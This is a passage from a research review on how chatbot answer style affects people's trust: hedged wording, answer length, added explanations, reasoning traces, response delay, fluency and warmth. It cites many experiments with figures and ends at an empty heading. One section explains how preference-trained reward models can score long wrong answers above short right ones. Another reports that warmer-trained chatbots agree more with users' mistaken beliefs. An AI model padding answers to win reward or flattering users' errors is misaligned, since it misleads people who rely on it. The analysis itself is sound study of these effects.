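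Filtering also assumes that people's rating of an answer doesn't depend on the other answers they have seen. In the experiment, a third of explanations began "I am not sure". A chatbot that followed the rule on easy questions would rarely hedge, so people might notice each hedge more, or they might stop expecting hedges and skim past them.

The rule can't be better than the model confidence it depends on, and an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78 leaves many errors with high confidence. That range is fairly typical. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects published figures, mostly for models from 2024 or earlier, including an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. It also calculates that if a model has an AUC of 0.71 and is wrong 25% of the time, getting errors down to 5% means withholding 52% of the right answers. A chatbot that hedged enough to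 flag most of its errors would likewise cast doubt on many correct answers.

The rule also poses a practical problem because it needs one prompt to read out the probability and another to write the explanation. Developers could instead ask the model how sure it is, but Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, review studies in which the probabilities consistently separate right from wrong answers better than the model's stated confidence does. Stated confidence also tends to be too high. In a preregistered test of newer models, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones.

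Further training may help, within limits. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes training models to communicate their own uncertainty. On a harder version of the MMLU questions, one measure of AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.72 when the training questions came from the same collection, but reached 0.59 when they came only from school maths or only from trivia.

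Confidence scores that are merely too high are the lesser problem, since people can learn to discount them. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people use an AI's percentage confidence to predict whether its judgement was correct, and told them the result each time. Those who saw an overconfident AI predicted correctly in 55% of the first ten rounds and 87% of the last ten. However, the study's scores distinguished correct judgements from errors far better than real models' scores do, and few chatbot users find out immediately whether each answer was right. Even under these conditions, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern when the researchers reversed the scores so that high confidence meant a probable error.

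### Why better ratings did not lead to better answers

Matched wording improved people's ratings but not the accuracy of their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Overall, participants got 51% of questions right with GPT-3.5's help and 45% with PaLM2's, while the models alone got 52% and 47%. Participants gave the model's answer in 82% of responses.

Doubting an answer helps only if the reader can find a better one, and these readers knew little about the subjects. Suppose an answer to a four-option question is marked "I am not sure" and has a 40% chance of being right. The other three options average 20% each, so a reader who switches at random halves their chance of being right. In general, if the model's answer is right with probability $p$, a random switch is right with probability $(1-p)/3$, which is greater than $p$ only when $p$ is below a quarter. The model's confidence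 in its preferred option out of four is never below a quarter. So as long as that confidence is roughly calibrated, somebody who knows nothing about physics should accept the model's answer even when it is marked as unsure.

When people overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Random guesses among the other three options would have been right about 20% of the time. These participants evidently knew something about the questions, but they would have been right more often if they had kept the model's answer.

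So the flat accuracy figures are weak evidence that matched wording is useless. Outside the laboratory, a person who doubts an answer can search for a better source, ask a pharmacist or put off the decision, and the experiment allowed none of these. It also matters whether people have information of their own. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), participants judged which colour had the most dots in a moving display, then saw an AI's prediction and confidence and could change their answer. Because they could see the dots themselves, a low confidence score from the AI gave them a reason to stick with their own view. Better discrimination by the AI did improve their decisions.

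### How far the results apply to newer models

The GPT-3.5 answers date from August to October 2023 and the PaLM2 answers from January 2024. All three models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with current models. Some of the findings are more likely than others to still hold.

The finding that people overestimate chatbots is the most fragile because it depends on which questions the researchers chose. They picked questions to cover the range of model confidence fairly evenly, so they included far more hard ones than a random sample would have. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. GPT-3.5 got 63% on the full MMLU set and 55% on the selected questions. A reader who gives every answer a 77% chance of being right would overestimate GPT-3.5 by 22 points on the selected questions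 and 14 points on the full set, but would underestimate a model that is right 85% of the time.

The discrimination gap doesn't depend on the average in this way. If anything, the selection made the models look worse at discrimination, since GPT-4o mini's AUC was 0.85 on the larger sample and 0.78 on the experiment's questions.

The closest thing to a test with a newer model is a small study. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 items from a critical-thinking test, each with an answer and explanation that GPT-5 had written in August 2025. Eight of the answers were right. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning, so an attentive reader could have noticed that the conclusion did not follow.

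Many did not. The researchers sorted the explanations into short, medium and long, and estimated how often people judged each kind correctly. Turned into rates of acceptance, the estimates are as follows:

| Length of explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 76% |
| Medium | 81% | 46% |
| Long | 80% | 69% |

With short explanations, people accepted wrong answers about as often as right ones. The apparent advantage of medium length deserves little weight because there were only seven wrong answers across the three lengths, just over two per length, so the particular questions may explain it. The uncertainty around each estimate is also wide. For example, people caught an estimated 54% of the wrong medium-length answers, with a 95% interval of 36% to 71%. Planted errors are an imperfect substitute for a model's own mistakes, which usually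 come with reasoning that leads to the wrong conclusion instead of contradicting it.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compares how people judged right and wrong AI answers that came with different kinds of explanation. Only one kind led people both to accept more of the right answers and to reject more of the wrong ones than when they saw the solution alone.

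## Longer answers and added explanations

A chatbot answer can be longer because it uses more words to make the same points, adds an explanation to a bare answer, or shows its working, such as the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. The Irvine experiments, in which people were more confident in longer explanations, varied the words and the reasons together. Separating the two is useful because an explanation can contain something that reveals a mistake, which extra words alone can't do.

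### More words for the same content

Friedman and colleagues found that people caught more of the errors in medium-length answers (54%) than in short (25%) or long ones (31%). But GPT-5 wrote only one answer to each question, without a set length, so the short, medium and long answers were to different questions. The cleanest test would be to write one answer at several lengths with the same content and show each reader one version. Friedman and colleagues recommend this for future work, with versions of roughly 50, 100 and 150 words.

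Nobody saw the same question with both a short answer and a long one, so the results can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the question. Friedman and colleagues say their statistical model deals with this by giving each question its own baseline, but there were too few wrong answers at each length for any model to separate the two effects. The "long" answers were also at most 150 words, which is brief for a chatbot, so the study didn't test answers that fill several screens.

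There is also some evidence that length doesn't matter. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), who ran the experiment about animals and mirrors, had 407 people in the United Kingdom read about an imaginary city where experts recommended a risk budget for a new flood barrier. Participants then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The researchers measured persuasion by how far participants' confidence in the experts fell on a scale from 0 to 100.

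Some participants talked to an assistant that explained its points in terms of their job, studies or hobbies, which lengthened its answers from about 98 words to about 119. When the researchers added answer length to their statistical model, it did not significantly predict persuasion (p = 0.38). Among people who talked to the same version of the assistant, longer answers were also no more persuasive.

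This is a weak test of the effect of length. The difference was only 21 words and was a side effect of the personal references, so length and personal references varied together almost perfectly. Among people who had the same version, answers varied by only a few words. Based on a rough calculation from the published p-value, the data are compatible with an extra 13 words adding about 2 points of persuasion. At that rate, 100 extra words would add about 15 points, more than the 11-point fall from the most persuasive version. The results are therefore consistent with either a large effect of length or none.

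The scenario also had no correct answer, so the study can't show whether length makes people accept errors. If anything, the personal references made a neutral-sounding assistant less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the references diluted the arguments, though they didn't test this. The milder reasons to quit smoking seem to have had a similar effect in the study by Weaver and colleagues.

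### An added explanation

There is much better evidence on what happens when a chatbot explains its answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight trivia questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was wrong on four of them. Theta gave either a one-sentence answer or that sentence plus a paragraph of explanation, with or without three links to sources. The researchers had generated the explanations in the summer of 2024 by asking ChatGPT why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

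| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because of how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had got right, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible.

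Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5, though Kim and colleagues don't report that difference as significant. People also rated how well Theta had justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. An explanation raised the average rating from 2.58 to 5.52 when the answer was right and from 2.81 to 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also seem to have satisfied people's curiosity. Without one, 71% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question about a right answer and 65% about a wrong one. With one, both figures fell to 28%, so people given a wrong answer were much less likely to ask a question that could have revealed the mistake.

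Whether explanations do more good than harm depends on how often the chatbot is right. In this experiment, they led to 11 more correct decisions for every 100 right answers and 4.6 fewer for every 100 wrong ones, so they would help overall if the chatbot was right more than about 30% of the time. Most chatbots easily pass that mark on trivia. Adding an explanation to an answer that already had sources led to 6.5 more correct decisions per 100 right answers but 8.7 fewer per 100 wrong ones, so it helps overall only if the chatbot is right more than about 57% of the time. These calculations treat all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer about a medicine does more damage than rejecting a right one, the chatbot has to be right more often for an explanation to help overall.

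Explanations can help readers when the error shows in the text. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so something else about those three questions may explain part of the difference. A better model will probably contradict itself less often, which leaves readers with fewer of these clues.

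Sources were the only addition that moved people in the right direction on both right and wrong answers, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, people who opened a link ended up with the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. The links were also real and relevant, which a chatbot's links aren't always.

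### Visible reasoning

Reasoning models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and several chatbots show users a summary of it. A trace looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but it may not be accurate. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested whether seeing a trace helps people judge the answer. The researchers recruited high-school graduates who knew some physics, chemistry and mathematics, and gave them eight problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges that most of them couldn't solve. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers, half of which were wrong. Participants were in five groups of 25 and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

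One group saw only the solution. Each of the other groups also saw the full trace, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or an explanation with arguments for and against it. A different model wrote both kinds of explanation after the answer had been generated.

| What readers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
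|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Explanation for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The paper's abstract describes traces and one-sided explanations as persuasive but not informative, because they lead people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. That fits the one-sided explanations, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as Theta's did. But it doesn't fit the traces, since people who saw one accepted 15 points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. The paper's own measure of false trust, in the last column, was highest for people who saw no explanation.

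The for-and-against explanation helped readers most on wrong answers. The paper describes it as the only kind that improved judgments of both right and wrong answers, but by its own figures the summary also did this, by a smaller margin. Compared with readers given the one-sided explanation, those who saw both sides accepted right answers about 6 points less often and wrong answers about 11 points less often. This makes sense, since arguing both sides gives readers objections they couldn't have thought of themselves. Both kinds of explanation lengthen the answer, so the difference also shows that the content of the added text matters.

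These differences are all uncertain because each percentage in the first two columns rests on about 100 judgments, which gives a margin of error of around 14 points on the difference between two groups. The only change from the solution-only group that reaches that size is the higher acceptance of right answers with a trace. The increase in accepted right answers with a one-sided explanation falls just short. The 7-point drop in accepted errors with the for-and-against version could easily be chance and deserves a larger experiment.

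Readers in the study found 83% of the one-sided explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but only 56.5% of the traces, even though only the traces were written while the model was working out its answer. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't. The paper's figures imply that about 55% of the answers whose traces readers found helpful were right, compared with about 44% of the others. Finding a trace helpful was therefore only a weak sign that the answer was right, but readers treated it as a strong one.

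In *Seeing the Reasoning* (2026), Sun, Wei and colleagues showed 68 people a chatbot's answers to short factual questions, with reasoning that was either sound or contained a planted error. In their example, the chatbot correctly says that Miami is not on the West Coast, but the faulty reasoning starts by placing Miami in California. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with faulty reasoning. Rejecting the Miami answer because of its faulty reasoning would be underreliance, since the answer is correct. But most people probably knew where Miami is and didn't need the reasoning. The study is a better guide to how people react to visible mistakes on easy questions than to how they use reasoning they can't check.

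### The time an answer takes

Visible reasoning also makes people wait, and they could take the wait as a sign of effort. Sun and colleagues showed the reasoning at once, after a short delay, or only when people pressed a button, and found no significant difference. Each group had only 22 or 23 people, and people accepted most answers anyway, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested at New York University how a delay affects people's ratings of a chatbot's replies. They had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing or advice tasks and delayed the first word of each reply by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The rest of the text always appeared at the same speed. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the replies as more thoughtful after 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds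 (6.11) than after 2 seconds (5.76). They also rated the replies as more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it to mean that the AI was thinking or processing.

Participants in the study wrote their own prompts and GPT-4o replied to each one live, so the answers differed from person to person. Accounts of the study sometimes describe the answers as identical, including one in WSN (2026), a student newspaper at the university, which says that the chatbot gave the same answers at every speed. The comparison is still fair because the researchers assigned people to the delays at random, so there is no reason to think the slower groups got better replies. Tan told WSN that a designer who wanted a model to seem more powerful than it is could simply make it slow.

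But the delay had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the information, and nobody in this study had to decide whether a factual answer was correct. The study is evidence that people take a pause as a sign of effort, but only indirect evidence that a pause makes errors more believable.

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found a larger effect for identical text. It used data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models, see the answers side by side and vote for the better one. To save money, the site sometimes replayed an answer that the same model had already given to the same question. A new answer streamed onto the screen as the model produced it, typically over about 4 seconds, while a replay typically took 0.3 seconds. The site chose at random which one a visitor got.

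The researchers found 265 texts that had received decisive votes both when streamed and when replayed almost at once. These texts won 57% of those votes when streamed and 29% when replayed. Voters could also attach labels to explain their choice. They were 7 percentage points more likely to call a replay incorrect, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 23 points less likely to call it complete. The labels are optional, and people may pick them to justify a preference they already have. Still, the way the text arrived affected what people said about its accuracy.

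The website's designers had instead expected faster answers to seem more fluent or reliable. An instant answer may look like a stock reply, or people may skim a block of text but follow one that appears gradually. The data don't show which explanation is right. Part of the penalty came from the contrast with a neighbouring answer that was still appearing, because replays drew fewer approving clicks beside a fresh answer than beside another replay. Many of the questions were simple and often repeated, and the ten most common accounted for 62% of the answers that the draw could affect.

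Among streaming answers, Chen and colleagues found no sign that slower ones did better. Their estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the time an answer took. This is consistent with the New York experiment because the website shows both answers together once both models have started. A slow start by one model therefore delays the other's answer too, so voters can't reward it. The two studies suggest that people give an answer some credit for a pause before it begins and a good deal for seeing it written out, but no one has detected any credit for slower writing.

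### Whether longer answers are more often right

Readers would be right to give longer answers more credit if those answers were much more often correct. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) checked this for medical questions in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*. They gave 169 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared the lengths of right and wrong answers.

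When the models answered directly, right answers had a median length of 280 tokens and wrong ones 256. The difference was statistically significant but tiny. The researchers measured it with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random right answer is longer than a random wrong one, minus the chance that it is shorter. Cliff's delta converts simply to the AUC that other researchers use for discrimination:

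$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1+\delta}{2}$$

A delta of 0.04 corresponds to an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance. In a second condition, every model first received the same report of relevant evidence from a radiology reference source. The median length was then 660 tokens for right answers and 668 for wrong ones, and the AUC was 0.498.

The evidence reports more than doubled the length of the answers and raised the average share of models that got a question right from 74% to 81%. The evidence caused the improvement, but someone comparing the two sets of answers could wrongly credit the extra length. Within either set, length was useless for telling which answers to believe.

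These figures cover one subject and one format, and they combine models whose accuracy ranged from 37% to 88% when they answered directly. Some models could write longer answers when they are struggling and others when they know more, and the two patterns could cancel out. Length might therefore still be informative within a single model, but a user would have to know which kind of model they were using. In the same data, agreement among the 34 models was a much better cue. When the models answered directly, the typical share choosing the most popular answer was 88% if that answer was right and 56% if it was wrong, which gives an AUC of 0.91. The most popular answer was wrong on only 16 questions, and on a few of those nearly all the models made the same mistake. Still, a reader would probably learn more from asking a second and a third chatbot than from the length of the first one's answer.

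### How a taste for length enters training

Chatbots usually explain themselves without being asked. Kim and colleagues think this is probably because people prefer detailed answers and training on those preferences passes them on to the model. Psychologists had already found that people favour longer and more detailed explanations. Chen and colleagues report that by 2024, research had identified length as the most prominent feature, other than accuracy, that affects which chatbot answer people vote for.

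The way this happens is easiest to see in the usual form of reward model. It gives each answer a score $r$, and developers adjust the scores so that they predict which of two answers raters will choose:

$$P(\text{raters prefer A to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose that raters who see two equally accurate answers pick the one that is twice as long 60% of the time. To match their choices, the reward model has to score the longer one higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose also that raters often can't check the facts, so that when one answer is right and the other is an equally long wrong one, they pick the right one only 65% of the time. Being right is then worth ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. If the two effects simply add up, a wrong answer that is four times as long gets 0.81 for its length and beats a short right one. (The percentages are invented, but any taste for length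 has this kind of effect if raters are bad enough at spotting errors.)

Training then amplifies raters' mild preference for longer answers. The training algorithm reinforces whatever raises the score, and a model can always write more, even when it can't find the right answer. The reward model may also extend the trend to lengths the raters never saw. If they preferred 200 words to 100, it may score 1,000 words higher still, even though the raters might not have wanted an answer that long.

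This can happen even if no rater likes padding. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so preferring them may be reasonable on average. That also makes the problem hard to fix. A developer could subtract a penalty for length from each score, and in the example a penalty of 0.41 for every doubling of length would exactly cancel the advantage. But it would also remove the reward for detail that readers need. Having raters compare answers of similar length avoids that problem, but then their choices don't show how long an answer should be.

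More recent work looks beyond length to how explanations affect readers. In 2025, Kim and colleagues argued that developers should test and optimise explanations for appropriate reliance as well as for how satisfying people find them. In their experiment, people thought explanations justified wrong answers just as well as correct ones, so satisfaction was not a reliable guide to appropriate reliance. The 2026 study of reasoning traces attributes the persuasiveness of one-sided explanations to preference training. That is a reasonable guess, but the study didn't compare models with and without such training. Neither paper measured how strongly a current reward model favours length.

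The compar:IA results complicate training on public votes, because a reward model is normally given only the text. If one visitor watched an answer unfold and voted for it, and another saw the same words appear at once and voted against it, the reward model would be trained on contradictory votes for the same text. If a site replayed some models' answers more often than others', the reward model could learn to penalize the way those models write, when voters were actually reacting to the replays.

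## Polished and conversational prose

Communication scientists at Radboud University tested whether polished writing can make up for factual errors. Their 2026 experiment used four versions of a chatbot conversation about *The Lord of the Rings*, which were either fluent or not and either contained errors or didn't. Most readers missed the errors, even though they had to pass a quiz on the subject first. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, people rated an eloquent chatbot that gave false information just as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

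The quiz makes this more worrying than a similar result on an obscure topic. People who rated GPT-3.5's answers to exam questions mostly lacked the knowledge to spot a mistake, but these readers had at least some of it and didn't use it. Psychologists know a similar lapse as the Moses illusion. When someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, although they know that the ark was Noah's. The wrong name fits the story well enough for them to read past it, and a chatbot's errors often fit in the same way. (Passing a general quiz doesn't guarantee that somebody knows the particular fact a chatbot has got wrong, so some readers may simply not have known better.)

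It is less clear how much the polish itself contributed. The two chatbots that tied differ in two ways. If fluency adds $f$ points to a chatbot's rating and errors take away $e$ points, the fluent chatbot with errors scores $f - e$ points more than the curt one without. A tie means that $f$ and $e$ are about equal, which is true if both are large and also if both are zero. These invented ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show the two cases:

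| Version | If fluency and errors both matter | If neither matters |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent, no errors | 6 | 5 |
| Fluent, with errors | 5 | 5 |
| Curt, no errors | 5 | 5 |
| Curt, with errors | 4 | 5 |

The second case is plausible. If most readers missed the errors, the errors can't have lowered the average rating much, and a small boost from fluency would be enough to produce a tie. The tie is therefore better evidence that readers failed to penalise errors than that polish has a strong effect. Comparing the fluent and curt versions with the same facts, which the four-way design allows, is a cleaner test of polish. The university attributes the result to fluent language, which fits the first case.

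A "curt" reply is usually short and a little unfriendly as well as less fluent, so readers may have reacted to any of these qualities.

### A conversational manner

People found false health information more credible when a chatbot was more conversational, according to an experiment by Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State University. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes the experiment for Penn State. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person submitted one question from a set of samples, received a false answer in a more or less conversational style, and rated the chatbot's credibility. One answer claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

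Liao and Sundar explain this by the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines lack human intuition and can't make subjective judgments. Someone who applies it to a health assistant will be a little cautious, since good medical advice seems to need judgment as well as facts. Liao and Sundar found that a conversational chatbot weakens this heuristic. Sundar suggests that an answer to a person's exact question seems tailored to them, something earlier machines couldn't offer.

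People also believe that machines are more objective and accurate than humans. A conversational style doesn't seem to give people a reason to drop that belief, so a chatty health assistant may benefit from seeming both human and machine-like. That would explain why a friendly manner doesn't make a chatbot seem less rigorous.

The explanation is plausible but harder to establish than the effect, because the researchers controlled how conversational the chatbot was and could only measure what people believed about machines. Someone who already finds an answer credible might then be more inclined to think the machine has good judgment.

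Every answer in the experiment was false, so the study measured only overreliance. It couldn't have detected whether a conversational style raises trust in correct answers just as much.

Liao and Sundar also tried to make people more doubtful. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A second group had to click a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer before they could go on, a third could click such a button if they wished, and a fourth had no way to check. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

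People who choose to check an answer may already doubt it, so the lower trust in the third group could partly reflect who clicked. The required check is better evidence because everyone in that group had to click. The icon probably did so little because it was another general warning, while the button gave people information about the answer in front of them.

An honest check of a false answer can only lower trust. If a chatbot is usually right, most checks would confirm its answers, and people might stop checking. Some people don't check at all. In the experiment with the mirror question, Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which pages the 199 participants opened. For all six questions, 82 participants opened a page that wasn't an AI tool, while 63 didn't open one for any question. An optional button would probably mostly help people who already check.

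### Clear answers with weaker support

Polish can also win out when people compare two answers side by side. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and then writes its answer from what it finds. For each of 30 questions, they made a better answer from relevant passages that covered the question well, and a worse one that either came from the model's memory alone or covered only one aspect of the topic.

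Crowd workers rated which answer in each pair they trusted more, on a five-point scale, and favoured the better answer in only 84 of 300 judgments. When they saw the same pairs again with truthful notes attached, such as a statement that an answer had no traceable origin, they favoured the better answer in 165, just over half. In 69 cases, people switched from preferring the worse answer to preferring the better one.

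People's comments suggest that some chose the worse answer because it was clearer or more detailed, or because it gave them something to act on. One person liked that an answer named practical resources. Specific examples often made an answer seem more trustworthy, whether or not they were accurate. These comments are only a hint, because people can be wrong about why they chose something and the researchers didn't vary clarity separately.

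A "worse" answer in this study was not necessarily wrong. A model can answer correctly from memory, and a narrow answer can be what somebody wants. One participant found a broader answer unhelpful because the question asked specifically about meat dishes. Another question asked for the best Marvel film, which has no correct answer. So some people who trusted the "worse" answer were making a reasonable choice.

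The 300 judgments also came from only 21 people. Six of them did every task and supplied 180 of the judgments, so the totals mostly describe the taste of six crowd workers. When tested on what each answer covered, people were right 425 times out of 600 (71%), so some of the preferences may just reflect careless reading.

In 2023, Samia Kabir and colleagues at Purdue University collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and found that 52% contained incorrect information. They then asked 12 programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time, saying they were comprehensive and well written, and overlooked the errors in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time.

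The error rate describes an early ChatGPT and is no guide to current models. The programmers' behaviour is more interesting now. They missed many errors even though they knew how to program, but they still preferred the human answers about two times in three, so the chatbot's polish did not generally win them over. Most of ChatGPT's answers were also longer than necessary, so the study can't separate the effect of good writing from that of length.

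Clear writing may not always make a text more believable. In another early study, *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge texts by humans and by language models in several interfaces. People rated the AI's texts as clearer and more engaging, but they found the two kinds of text about equally credible in every interface and saw no difference in competence or trustworthiness. One possible reason is that the human texts were already good enough. Readers may mark down a clumsy text without giving a slightly better text more credit than a good one.

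### Friendliness

Chatbots are often friendly as well as fluent, so an experiment that compares a chatty answer with a dry one may be measuring the effect of friendliness. Yazan and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the substance of each answer fixed. They generated neutral answers with GPT-4.1 and had the warm chatbot rewrite them with emotional words and emojis. Every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!" and closed by offering to explore the topic further. Participants' warmth ratings averaged 5.66 for the warm chatbot and 4.78 for the neutral one.

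The researchers' statistical models measure the effect on agreement in log-odds, which are hard to picture, so the table converts the results into approximate percentages for a typical participant and question.

| What the participant did | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a right answer | 75% | 85% | 0.057 |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 35% | 53% | 0.030 |
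| Got the question right after seeing a wrong answer | 15% | 12% | 0.347 |

Only the second row passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, so Yazan and colleagues emphasise it and conclude that warmth makes people agree more with a chatbot when it is wrong. However, the first row only just misses the threshold, and warmth raised the log-odds of agreement by almost the same amount for right answers (0.66) as for wrong ones (0.72). The simplest reading is that warmth made people somewhat more likely to agree with whatever the chatbot said. The size of the effect is also very uncertain. Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight increase to almost four times the odds.

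The third row seems to contradict the second, since agreeing more often with wrong answers should make people less accurate. The explanation is probably that each question had four options, so some people who picked the chatbot's wrong answer would otherwise have picked a different wrong one. Across all the questions, people with the warm chatbot were slightly more accurate, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.225). As with added explanations, whether the extra agreement helps people overall depends on how often the chatbot is right.

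Warmth made no detectable difference to whether people checked answers. The warm answers were a little longer because they included a greeting and a closing offer, but they weren't obviously more polished, and an editor might call them less so. Friendliness can therefore raise agreement without better prose, and it may explain some of the credibility of Liao and Sundar's conversational chatbot.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether seeming human makes a chatbot more believable. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) tested 2,165 people in the United States with a mock chatbot that replied in text or in text and speech, and called itself "I" or "the system". Adding speech made the chatbot seem more human and its information more accurate, while "I" made the information seem more accurate in only one of the contexts tested. In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot* (Kellij and Kerstholt,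 2025), human-like wording did not significantly change how much 606 people trusted a chatbot. A voice is a much stronger sign of a person than a pronoun, so small changes of wording may be too weak to matter.

Personality may matter more than human-likeness. Hsieh and colleagues at the University of Washington had 190 people assess answers from chatbots with different personalities. People found the information more credible when they perceived the chatbot as agreeable or conscientious. But they may have perceived a chatbot as conscientious because they found its answer convincing.

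People's existing beliefs seem to matter more than any of this. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had US adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate and analysed the conversations. Positive wording and richer content were associated with higher credibility ratings, but the main predictors were participants' own characteristics, such as whether they accepted the scientific consensus, how familiar they were with ChatGPT and how young they were. Participants in Yazan's experiment were likewise affected much more by how hard they thought a question was for the chatbot than by the chatbot's warmth.

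Training a chatbot to sound warmer can also lower its accuracy by up to 30% and makes it 40% more likely to go along with a user's mistaken beliefs, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *OII researcher Franziska Sofia Hafner explains why friendly chatbots make more mistakes*. Yazan and colleagues rewrote finished answers, so their warm and neutral chatbots gave the same facts, but a developer who trains a warmer model can't assume the facts will stay the same. If the warmer model is less accurate, people may agree more with a chatbot that is wrong more often.

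If researchers ask a model for a friendly answer and a neutral answer separately, the two may differ in what they claim as well as in tone. People might then rate the friendly one differently because of its content. Rewriting a single answer in two styles avoids most of this problem, as long as someone checks that the facts haven't changed.

### Good organisation and fluency on its own

Some of what people like about polished answers is useful. Someone resetting a router needs the steps in the right order, and a correct answer that puts the second step in the fourth paragraph may not help. The participants who told Łajewska and Balog that they wanted clear answers they could act on were being reasonable. But it is a mistake to treat clarity and ease of use as evidence that an answer is true.

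Experiments on trust tend to miss the benefit of good organisation because they measure whether people accept an answer, not whether they understand it or can use it. Suppose two versions of a correct answer are equally convincing, but 90% of readers can follow the organised one and only 60% can follow the muddled one. A study that only asked how credible each version was would find no difference. If the answer is wrong, the organised version does more harm, because more readers can carry out the bad advice.

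Organisation can also make errors easier to find if it shows where each claim comes from. Łajewska and Balog tried three kinds of note. One listed the passages behind an answer, another linked each statement to its source, and the third listed topics the answer had left out. Linking each statement shifted the most judgments from the worse answer to the better one (27 of 100, against 23 for the list of passages and 19 for the missing topics). These differences are too small to rank the three kinds, and the questions differed as well. Still, a reader who doubts one sentence can check a link beside it much faster than a list at the end.

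Few studies have varied fluency alone. The older psychology experiments isolated it best, by changing only the colour of the text, and they found a small effect. Of the chatbot studies, the Radboud experiment comes closest because it varied fluency and errors independently, though its curt version may also have been shorter and colder. Liao and Sundar varied how conversational the chatbot was, and Yazan and colleagues varied its warmth. The Purdue researchers and Łajewska and Balog compared answers that differed in many ways.

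A better experiment would rewrite each of a set of right and wrong answers in both smooth and clumsy prose, keeping the claims, length, structure and friendliness the same. Each reader would see one version of each answer and estimate the chance that it was right. If fluency only raises confidence, ratings of right and wrong answers should rise together and the AUC should stay the same. If smooth prose also helps readers follow an argument well enough to spot its flaws, the AUC should rise.

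## An assured tone

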